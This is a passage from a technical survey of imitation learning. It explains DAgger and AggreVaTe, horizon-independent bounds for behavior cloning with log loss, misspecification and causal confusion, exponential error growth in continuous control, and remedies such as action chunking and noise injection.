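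The difference matters when the learner can't match the expert everywhere and its mistakes vary in cost. Suppose a simple policy can match the expert either at the cliff's edge, which accounts for 1% of its states, or on a wide stretch of road, which accounts for 5%, but not both. For simplicity, the example keeps these frequencies fixed. A mistake costs 100 at the edge and 1 on the wide stretch. Minimizing disagreements selects the policy that errs at the edge, with an average cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1 per decision. AggreVaTe favors the policy that errs on the wide stretch, because its average cost is only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

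The guarantee for AggreVaTe has the form

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tε_class,

plus terms that vanish as the number of rounds grows. Here ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go of the best available policy's actions, compared with the best action in each state. The factor u is gone because each mistake now counts at its own cost instead of the highest cost any mistake could have.

These estimates are slow to collect. A kart lap of 1,000 decisions gives DAgger 1,000 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one estimate, for one action in one state. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. In problems such as labeling text, a program can often calculate the cost-to-go quickly, so collecting estimates is less of an obstacle. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to neural networks by directly adjusting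 the network's weights in the direction that lowers the expected cost.

AggreVaTe can also underestimate the cost of an action for the learner, because Q assumes that the expert takes over afterward. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road, so that road has the lower cost-to-go, but the learner can't and eventually falls. Although a policy that takes the safe road exists, AggreVaTe doesn't find it. Ross and Bagnell also propose reversing the order, so that the expert drives first, the learner finishes, and Q reflects the learner's own ability. However, the guarantee for this version is useful only for policies whose states are close to the ones used for exploration, and a safe-road policy reaches very different states from an expert on the narrow road.

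### The demands on the expert

DAgger needs an expert who is available in every round and can label any state. This is easy when the expert is a planning program, as in Mario, but takes a lot of effort when it is a person. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends partly on whether one counts recorded runs or labels. Querying the expert does not improve the worst-case guarantee per recorded run, but *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a variant of DAgger that requests a label for one random state per run can need fewer labels than cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

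People can also find the labels hard to give. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to train a small drone to fly between trees with one camera. From the second round on, the pilot gave labels by moving a joystick that had no effect on the drone. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and corrected late when the drone suddenly swung toward a tree. The researchers added a line to the video to show roughly where the current command would lead, and replayed the flights at a third of their speed for labeling. They also let the pilot take over before a crash, so the dataset lacked some of the most dangerous states. With these changes, the drone needed no interventions indoors after three rounds, and in all it avoided more than 680 trees over more than three kilometers of flight.

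In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, labeling the robot's own runs worked less well than giving more demonstrations. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more to train one policy, and labeled 40 of the robot's runs, in two rounds, to train another with DAgger. The DAgger policy succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

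Two causes are plausible. First, the robot's mistakes led to states that called for complicated recoveries, such as backing away from the cluster, and the DAgger policies had higher errors on held-out data. Second, the labels were inconsistent. When five of the students labeled runs they had driven themselves, their labels correlated with their actual controls at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The study was small and used only two rounds, so it is weak evidence against DAgger with a reliable expert. In the group's simulations with an error-free expert, DAgger beat cloning with linear policies and matched it with flexible decision trees. Later methods for robots and vehicles let the person decide when to take over.

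Even a consistent expert may know something that the learner can't observe. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who steers a robot around an obstacle that its sensors miss. The robot learns the detour and takes it even when there is no obstacle. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) attributes such failures to policy averaging. When several situations look the same to the learner, the best it can do by imitation is to average the expert's actions across them.

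Labels on the learner's own states don't teach it to look for information that the expert already has. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a note on the wall says which. The expert already knows, so it goes straight to the correct door. The learner should read the note first, but in every state the expert's label is to go to a door. The learner therefore guesses, and is wrong half of the time, however many rounds it trains. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) observes that the expert never demonstrates the exploration that the learner needs, and proposes combining the demonstrations with prior assumptions about the reward so that the learner has a reason to explore.

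The Mario planner had this kind of advantage, since it could access the game's full internal state while the learner had only features of recent images. That may partly explain why DAgger's best policy covered only about 70% of the average stage, although the limits of a linear policy could also be responsible. The forest drone had a similar problem with memory. Bagnell reports that it would often dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding another. He considers memory the best hope for improving such controllers.

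## When plain behavior cloning is enough

DAgger's demands on the expert are worth meeting only if cloning needs many more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues prove that it often doesn't. The number of demonstrations needed can stay the same however long the task is, provided that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies includes the expert and is not too large. The T²ε bound still holds, but Foster and colleagues also calculate the error that a sensible training method would leave after n demonstrations.

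### The logarithmic loss

Their analysis covers cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss, which is the standard loss for training language models. The policy gives every possible action a probability, and each recorded decision adds log(1/p) to the loss, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. A decision adds 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the total log loss over one run is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the policy would have chosen all of the expert's actions in that run. A policy that gives each of 100 correct actions a probability of 0.999 has P = 0.905 and a loss of 0.1. Minimizing the log loss therefore selects the policy that gives the complete recorded runs the highest probability.

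### Bounding the chance of any departure

The argument is simplest when the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic. Let q be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run, and let R be the range of the total reward. The learner loses no reward in a run without a departure and at most R in any other run, so its expected loss of reward is at most Rq.

The value of q is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving because, as in the proof of the T²ε bound, the two reach the same states with the same probabilities until their first disagreement. We can therefore use recordings of the expert to estimate how often the learner would depart from the expert in its own runs, without distortion from covariate shift. Foster and colleagues consider this perhaps the most critical step in their proof.

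The remaining question is how many demonstrations it takes to make q small. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert in 10% of runs. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 100 demonstrations is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, whether each one contains 100 decisions or 10,000. If Π is the set of candidates and |Π| is their number, the chance that any candidate with a departure probability above q agrees with all n demonstrations is at most |Π|(1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to a small number δ gives

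q ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n, and so lost reward ≤ R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, q is at most 1.7%. If the run has 100 decisions worth up to 1 each, R is 100 and the expected loss is at most 1.7. The older analysis treats the same 1.7% as a limit on the share of wrong decisions and multiplies it by T², which gives 168, more than the maximum possible loss of 100.

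The older figure is high because it allows for a learner whose errors are spread across many runs. A learner that erred independently on 1.7% of decisions would depart from the expert in about four-fifths of the demonstrations, so a few demonstrations would be enough to rule it out.

Foster and colleagues prove a version for the log loss that also covers candidate policies that choose actions at random, and it limits the lost reward to 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. A neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, so a measure of its complexity has to replace log|Π|. This measure is roughly d for policies that are linear in d features, but finding it for large networks is still a research topic. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how the number of demonstrations grows with T than for calculating that number.

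### Sparse and dense rewards, shared and separate policies

The formula can still depend on the horizon T through R or |Π|. Rewards are *sparse* if R stays fixed as the task gets longer, as when only the outcome counts, and *dense* if every decision can earn up to 1, so that R = T. The number of candidate policies, |Π|, depends on whether all steps share one policy or each has its own. If there are M possible rules for a single step, a shared policy has M candidates, but separate policies have M^T combinations, so log|Π| becomes T log M. The table gives the order of the lost reward and, in brackets, the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow to keep the loss the same when the task doubles in length.

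| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R log M / n (1×) | TR log M / n (2×) |
| Dense rewards | T log M / n (2×) | T² log M / n (4×) |

Quadratic growth remains only in the bottom right cell, where the lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also applies. Forward training uses a separate policy for each step, but nearly all practical systems use one network for all steps. A language model counts as a shared policy, although its input gets longer at each step.

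### Why interaction cannot help in general

In the same terms, DAgger's guarantee is of order uT log|Π|/n, where u is the recoverability from the second theorem. With a shared policy and dense rewards, this is better than cloning's guarantee only if u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on cloning in every such task. They construct one with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which any method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n.

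This can happen when a rare condition lasts the whole run. Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place in fog, and driving in clear weather gives no information about how the expert drives in fog. If engineers collect 1,000 drives, there is a 37% chance that none are foggy. In that case, neither cloning nor DAgger has any labels for fog, and the learner may be wrong at all T decisions of its first foggy drive, even though it could correct each mistake immediately.

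This result is for the worst case over all sets of policies, so interaction can still help with particular sets. When the learner uses a separate policy for each step, interaction replaces R with u in the bound, which reduces T² to uT if rewards are dense.

### Experts that act at random

If the expert is deterministic, one disagreement with it is enough to rule out a candidate policy. If the expert passes a tree on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise, one disagreement is only weak evidence against the candidate, and training has to compare how often each of them goes each way. With n demonstrations, the lost reward then falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

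The slower term in Foster and colleagues' bound is √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. If the actions it chooses between are equally good, as in Syed and Schapire's example, σ² is zero and the bound recovers the faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case with dense rewards, σ² is of order T², so the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² even for a single shared policy, and interaction can't prevent this. But if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, σ² and the number of demonstrations grow only in proportion to T.

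### Experiments at different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training policies on runs of 50 to 500 decisions. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and the Atari game BeamRider, in which the policy chooses among nine actions from the screen image. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same at every length. As the runs got longer, the learner's shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that longer runs helped because each one contains more examples.

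For text generation, a small transformer learned to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order by copying another transformer of the same design. Here the shortfall did increase with the length of the text. The increase was smaller in a simple driving task with obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the expert's rule becoming more complicated as the task gets longer, which makes log|Π| larger. They support this with a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, which rose with length and rose much more for brackets than for driving. Their explanation fits the theorem, but it also means that cloning needs more demonstrations for the many real tasks that become more complicated as they get longer, even if errors don't compound.

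In all these tests, the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the policies it could choose from were certain to include the expert's. The results therefore support the theorem when its main assumption holds, but the tests didn't cover cases where that assumption fails.

### When training stops short of the lowest loss

The theorem still applies when training is imperfect. If a policy's total log loss per run is within ε of the minimum, the expected lost reward increases by at most about Rε. Because ε is a total over the whole run, an excess of 0.001 per decision adds up to 0.1 over 100 decisions and to 1 over 1,000. A longer task therefore needs a smaller excess loss per decision for the same guarantee.

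Policies with nearly the same loss can also behave very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) followed cloned policies through training and found that the reward over long runs changed sharply from one update to the next, while the cloning loss barely changed. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which adds a little noise to the network's weights. Over a long run, unstable dynamics amplified the effect of this noise on the policy's actions. Many standard remedies failed, but a moving average of the weights from recent updates worked well. The effect appeared in both continuous control and text generation. Loss on the expert's data therefore may not be enough to choose between two saved versions of a policy, and engineers may need to run both.

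### When the learner cannot match the expert

A small model that copies a larger one may be unable to reproduce its behavior exactly, however much data it has. The same is true of a robot that can't observe everything its demonstrator could. Researchers call this *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse than the best available candidate a cloned policy can then be. They measure the difference between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions of whole runs, which is zero if the distributions are identical. The guarantee they look for has the form

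distance(learner) ≤ C × distance(best candidate) + a term that vanishes with more data.

With the log loss, C can grow in proportion to T even when no candidate gives any action a probability close to zero. Suppose the best candidate's distance from the expert is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the cloned policy's distance can be 0.01 at T = 100 and about 1 at T = 10,000. At a distance of about 1, its runs no longer look much like the expert's. More demonstrations shrink only the last term, so they don't help with this error.

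If candidate policies can give actions a probability of zero, no finite C is enough. Suppose an expert driver sounds the horn in one of every 1,000 drives. One candidate drives exactly like the expert but never sounds the horn, and another picks every action at random. A single recorded honk makes the first candidate's log loss infinite, so training selects the random driver. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of them into the student's probabilities when calculating the loss prevents this. C is then roughly proportional to T.

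They also prove that methods that add up a separate loss for each step can't generally do better than this. The proof covers forward training, although that method is interactive. But the proof relies on a task where the best candidate's distance from the expert is only 2^(−T), so it may not describe ordinary cases of misspecification.

The demonstrations contain enough information to keep C constant. The ρ-estimator does this by comparing the probabilities that pairs of candidates give to whole runs, but the calculation is impractical. For a simple class of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can reduce C to less than a power of T from demonstrations alone, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. They leave open whether other kinds of interaction could avoid this growth.

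Several other results identify cases where interaction does help a limited learner:

- Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule. DAgger can learn only the correction, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on how complicated the first step is.
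- *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that has to make some mistakes can find out which ones are costly only by interacting with the environment. AggreVaTe's estimates of the cost-to-go serve the same purpose.
- Viano, Moulin and Huang (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that with interaction, the learner's model only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, the total reward to expect when the expert is in control. This is often simpler than the expert's policy. Their algorithm did better than both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much less expressive than the expert's.

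### When the expert's actions contain errors

Noise in the demonstrations can produce an even larger gap. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that has access only to a corrupted version of the expert. The data needed to learn from recorded runs then grows exponentially with the horizon, while the data needed for interactive learning grows at most polynomially. For example, suppose noise corrupts 5% of the expert's actions and any corrupted action ends progress on the task. Only 0.6% of the recorded runs get through 100 decisions, so they contain almost no examples of the later stages. An interactive learner that has averaged out the noise in the early stages can reach the later ones itself and ask for labels there.

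The result is limited in scope because, as *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, it compares the learner with the clean expert, not the noisy one that supplied the data. According to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the interactive algorithm also requires knowledge of how the corruption works.

### Paying for labels instead of runs

Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, whereas *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* counts individual labels and compares cloning with DAgger at equal cost. Its variant of DAgger, which collects one label per run, loses at most about uT log|Π|/N with N labels. If each label costs C times as much as one decision in an ordinary demonstration, the same budget buys CN/T demonstrations, and cloning's bound is RT log|Π|/(CN). Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. With R = 100 and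 u = 5, an interactive label can cost up to about 20 times as much before that advantage disappears.

The method updates the policy after every label, so the next label comes from a state that the improved policy reached. In tests on four simulated robots with 1,000-decision runs, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The theory assumes discrete actions and a deterministic expert that the learner can match, whereas the robots had continuous actions, so the experiments don't test the theorem directly.

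Combining demonstrations with interaction can be better than using either alone. In a cliff example from the same work, the expert usually walks along the edge, where any mistake is fatal, and sometimes moves to a safe slope. A mistake on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A cloned learner gets stuck there because it has no example of leaving. A learner trained only through interaction keeps falling off the edge before it has seen much of it. The combined method learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few labels to learn how to leave the rest area.

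### Copying a cue instead of the expert's reasons

Cloning can also fail because the policy learns to rely on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the view of the road, and drives well.

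To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained the same networks on the same demonstrations with and without the previous action as an input, in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on demonstrations not used in training but also lowered the score in play.

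In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one that did not. But when the two policies drove, the one with the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Recording more expert driving may not help, because the recent path and the correct action nearly always agree while an expert is in control.

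De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. One way is to run the policies and compare their total rewards, which took tens of runs in the two control tasks. Another is to ask the expert about states where the policies disagree. In those tasks, this took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one and tens of thousands for the other to reach similar rewards. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games, and the method needs inputs that separate neatly into possible causes.

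Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the previous action is part of the policy's input, so it is not a hidden common cause in the technical sense. Cloning would learn the right rule given unlimited data that covers every state and a policy type that can match the expert. They attribute the failures to limited data or misspecification, which concentrate the learner's errors where feedback makes them worse. They also report reasonable results from repeating some of the earlier experiments with better optimization and different models. They agree that a hidden cause, such as something only the expert can see, would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

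Some policies can't drop the history from their input, because the current observation doesn't show everything they need. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tries, without any further interaction, to stop such policies from copying the previous action. All seven robot tasks in *BPP* (2026) also require memory.

Newer policies can instead depend too little on past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) studies diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In three simulated tasks, these policies' actions depended on past actions much less than the expert's did, so the researchers trained the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones.

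### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner can match the expert and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach.

In the *easy* regime, the set of candidate policies includes the expert, so enough data and a flexible enough model can bring the error close to zero, and cloning works. Spencer and colleagues place the standard benchmarks in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned policy scored 5,349 in Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and it matched the expert's 500 in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The largest gap was in Ant, a four-legged robot, at 3,353 against 4,186, but scores there varied widely. Both accounts would therefore predict the flat Walker2d result from Foster and colleagues, and that result can't show how well cloning works on harder problems.

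In the *hard* regime, the learner can't match the expert, and its mistakes lead it to states absent from the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues argue that quadratic growth is then unavoidable without further access to the expert. This is consistent with the ρ-estimator result because the two analyses measure misspecification differently. Spencer and colleagues fix an error rate per decision, while Rohatgi and colleagues start from a distance between whole runs, which can be large even when the error per decision is small.

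In the regime in between, which Spencer and colleagues call *Goldilocks*, the learner can't match the expert, but the demonstrations include at least a few examples of every state it will reach. Here a simulator can take the place of new labels. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator to find which states it reaches, gives more weight to the demonstrations from those states, retrains, and repeats. If the weights are accurate, the learner's extra cost grows in proportion to uT, as with DAgger. They speculate that many real problems belong in this regime and call for benchmarks that could test this.

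### Choosing between more demonstrations and interaction

DAgger's early successes are consistent with this newer theory. The linear learners in Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. were unlikely to be able to match their experts exactly, so a guarantee that assumes they can would not apply. Engineers can check for the same problem before collecting expert labels on the learner's own states. If a policy's error on its training demonstrations stays well above zero as the model and the dataset grow, the learner probably lacks the capacity or the information to match the expert, though an expert that acts at random can also keep the error above zero.

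A low error on the expert's data makes cloning more promising, but the policy may still fail if it relies on a cue that its own actions will change. The most direct check is to run the policy a few times, which needs no labels. If it gets stuck in states the expert could easily leave, labels on the learner's own states help. If it keeps making mistakes it can't recover from, it needs more demonstrations in the states just before those mistakes.

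The availability and quality of labels can matter as much as the task. Labels that are hard to get or unreliable, like the drone pilot's first ones, are a reason to collect more demonstrations or use a simulator instead. In distillation, a large language model can label any text its smaller student writes, at any time. The student is also unlikely to match its teacher exactly. Both features favor interaction, whether or not the student's mistakes are easy to correct.

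## Exponential error growth in continuous control, and two remedies

The bounds so far count the decisions where the learner's action differs from the expert's. That works when a policy picks one of nine joystick actions, but not when it outputs a steering angle or a motor torque. If the expert steers 3.2 degrees and the learner steers 3.2001, that counts as an error even though the difference is harmless.

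Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a small learning problem. The expert's action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1. After n error-free examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action, but in the worst case it almost never matches the action exactly. Its mismatch rate ε is then 1, and the bound T²ε exceeds the largest possible cost. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again but introduces small errors of its own. How large the errors are and how they change later in the run therefore matter more than how many there are.

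### Stability

A system is *stable* if the effect of a small push fades over time. Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t,

where u is the action. If something pushes x by 1 and the actions stay the same, the difference is 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and about 0.001 after ten. Even if every action is wrong by ε, the state is never off by more than ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2ε.

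The general definition compares two runs of the same system. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two runs, the distance between their states after t steps is at most

Cρ^t × (starting distance) + the sum over steps k of Cρ^(t−k) × (difference between the actions at step k).

In the example, C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. A larger C allows a push to grow for a while before it fades. A system is *open-loop* stable if a push fades in this way when the actions are fixed in advance, and *closed-loop* stable if it does so while a policy reacts to the state. An expert that keeps the system closed-loop stable soon undoes a small mistake, so stability plays much the same role as recoverability did for discrete actions.

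A policy can destabilize a system that is stable by itself. Suppose the expert always keeps the example system at x = 0 with u = 0, and the learner adopts the rule u = 0.7x. This rule matches every demonstration exactly, but it turns the system into x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t. An error of 0.001 then grows to 1 in 38 steps.

### The exponential lower bound

In that example, the learner could simply have done nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which no such easy choice also matches the demonstrations. Every system in the family is open-loop stable, and every expert keeps its system closed-loop stable. The systems and experts are all deterministic and smooth, meaning that their outputs change gradually, with limits on slope and curvature.

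Let ε now be the error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's states, measured as a distance between actions. Any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy has an expected extra cost, on some task in the family, of at least a constant times

1.05^T × ε,

up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and curved the learner's policy may be. The factor 1.05^T is 131 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200. The result covers behavior cloning as well as methods that know the cost function, because it depends only on the kind of policy they return. Adding the same random noise to the policy's actions in every state does not help.

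The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, a and b, and the policy chooses an amount u to add to a and an amount v to add to b. One choice of the constants gives these systems and experts:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next a | 1.4a + 0.6b + u | −0.9a + 0.6b + u |
| Next b | −0.6a + 0.2b + v | 0.2b + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4a − 0.6b | 0.9a − 0.6b |
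| Expert's v | 0.6a | 0 |

Without any action, a push fades in both systems. The demonstrations in this part of the task start at a = 0, where both experts choose u = −0.6b and v = 0. In both systems, a then stays at 0 and b falls to one-fifth of its previous value. The learner could therefore never tell which system it is in from more demonstrations of this kind.

Near zero, a smooth policy that matches these demonstrations must be roughly u = ka − 0.6b. Each step then multiplies a by 1.4 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.9 in system 2. For an error in a to shrink, k must be below −0.4 in system 1 but above −0.1 in system 2. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the error grow 15% per step in both systems, so an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in about 50 steps.

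Doing nothing would be safe but would not match the experts' −0.6b. In system 1, b restrains a, and a learner that copies −0.6b removes that restraint. The expert compensates with the term −1.4a, which has no effect in the demonstrations because a is always zero there.

The learner must also make an initial error in *a*, which comes from another region of the task, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. The estimation error moves *a* slightly away from zero at the next step.

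### What escapes the bound

If the learner knows how the system works, it can consider only policies that keep it stable. It can also use a less simple policy. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-number system that either keeps or flips the sign of x. With a growth factor of 1.2, it is

x_{t+1} = ±1.2x_t + u_t,

where the sign is fixed but unknown. No single rule u = kx shrinks the error for both signs. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels the system's own movement exactly. A policy with memory can work out the sign from one step. Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time, since each step has an even chance of ending the error, though an unlucky run makes it much larger.

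The lower bound therefore applies only to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have no randomness that varies with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why diffusion policies succeed even when the expert is deterministic. In their simulation of the hard system, the cloned policy performed worse when deployed as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system is stable without control.

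If the system is not open-loop stable, more elaborate policies are no longer enough in general. A second theorem gives an error growth factor of 2^T for any policy learned from demonstrations alone, including policies with memory or abrupt changes. At that rate, an error of one in a million reaches the ceiling in about 20 steps. The proof requires a state with many dimensions (43 for T = 100), so the theorem does not contradict the alternating policy's success in the one-number system, which is also unstable.

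Different demonstrations can still prevent exponential error growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly enough around its usual path, and the expert keeps the system stable, plain cloning's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. The lower bounds also describe worst cases. For example, Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker with real-valued joint controls, and its shortfall hardly changed on longer runs.

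### Action chunking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two practices already common in robotics. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a chunk of several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the policy uses a new observation to predict the next one.

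Observing the state less often can help because the learner's reactions may be causing errors to grow. In the system x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, the bad rule u = 0.7x increased an error by 20% at every step. If the learner instead plans two actions at a time, and its wrong reaction affects only the first, the error grows to 1.2 times its size and then halves, so 60% of it remains after each two-action chunk.

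This depends on the wrong reaction fading within the chunk. If every action in the chunk were off by 0.7x, the error would approach 1.4 times its original size, and longer chunks would not help. The theorem therefore assumes that the learner plans each chunk as if controlling some system that its own policy keeps stable. That system need not resemble the real one.

If the real system is also open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the learner's total error over a run is at most a constant, independent of T, times its error on the expert's data. Error is measured as the squared distance from the expert's states and actions, capped at 1 per step. The required chunk length is proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), so a system with ρ = 0.9 needs chunks 6.6 times as long as one with ρ = 0.5, if the other constants are equal. The guarantee does not cover a learner that predicts a long chunk but executes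 only its first action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm must fit parts together precisely. The expert was a deterministic policy that saw the full state. With 100 demonstrations, executing more actions per chunk greatly improved the success rate up to a point, whereas predicting more actions helped less. A fast low-level controller tracked the hand positions that the policy commanded, which makes the system approximately open-loop stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

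Researchers have since questioned how much of chunking's success in robotics comes from stability. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mainly help a policy with a short memory to copy a person with a longer one. If a person pauses before gripping an object, a policy that copies them from only two camera frames may wait forever, because the frames don't show how long it has already waited. The policy can avoid this by predicting a chunk that contains the whole pause.

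In their furniture-assembly task, policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when they executed six actions at a time. Policies trained on a scripted expert that used only the last two frames did best with one action at a time, but longer chunks helped again when the script included hidden pauses and repeated movements. Compounding errors clearly affected the best length only with 100 demonstrations, when even the policy that copied the simple script did best with four actions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small dataset may also explain the Tool Hang result. Alternatively, they suggest, the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the data depend on more than the current state.

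Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, find that part of chunking's benefit comes from using old observations. They tested *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot saw several steps earlier, before its latest errors had built up. On the 90 tasks of the Libero-90 benchmark, delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for ordinary single-step policies. On Tool Hang, delayed policies succeeded 51.6% of the time, chunking 75.2% and single-step policies 28.0%, so delay accounted for only half of the gain. They attribute the rest mainly to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several observations.

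Measurements give the stability assumption only weak support. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly altered one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the resulting deviation. Over 24 steps with the later actions fixed, the deviation clearly shrank for at most 5.5% of the states in any dataset and clearly grew for 3% to 31%. For most of the rest, the change was too small to count as either. Growth was much more common in the first eight steps, after which the deviation usually leveled off. The theorem allows early growth, since C can be larger than 1, but it requires the deviation to fade rather than level off. Letting the policy react at every step rarely made a growing deviation shrink.

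### Demonstrations with disturbances

The other practice changes the data instead of the policy, which is necessary when the system is unstable by itself. Engineers had been creating recovery data since ALVINN's shifted images. NVIDIA's *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a car with extra cameras to the left and right of the central one. Each side camera recorded roughly what the central camera would have seen if the car had been off-center. A program labeled these images with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds, and simulated the positions in between. The driver never had to leave the lane, but the labels were calculated, not recorded from an actual recovery.

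*Noise injection* disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the expert has to make real recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) matches the disturbances to the learner's own mistakes. It trains a policy on some initial demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's on the expert's states. It then adds random noise to later demonstrations, with the same pattern as these differences and scaled to a guess at the size of the final policy's errors. The demonstrations therefore include states like those the learner will reach, without the learner having to act.

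In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 17 controls, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. Its noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. When four people taught a robot to reach a bottle behind other objects, DART succeeded 79% of the time and plain cloning 49%. Doubling the variance of the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, possibly because people found it harder to demonstrate well.

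Zhang and colleagues use a simpler version that collects all the data at once. The robot carries out the expert's action plus noise of a fixed size σ, equally likely in every direction, but the dataset records the action the expert intended. About half the demonstrations have no noise.

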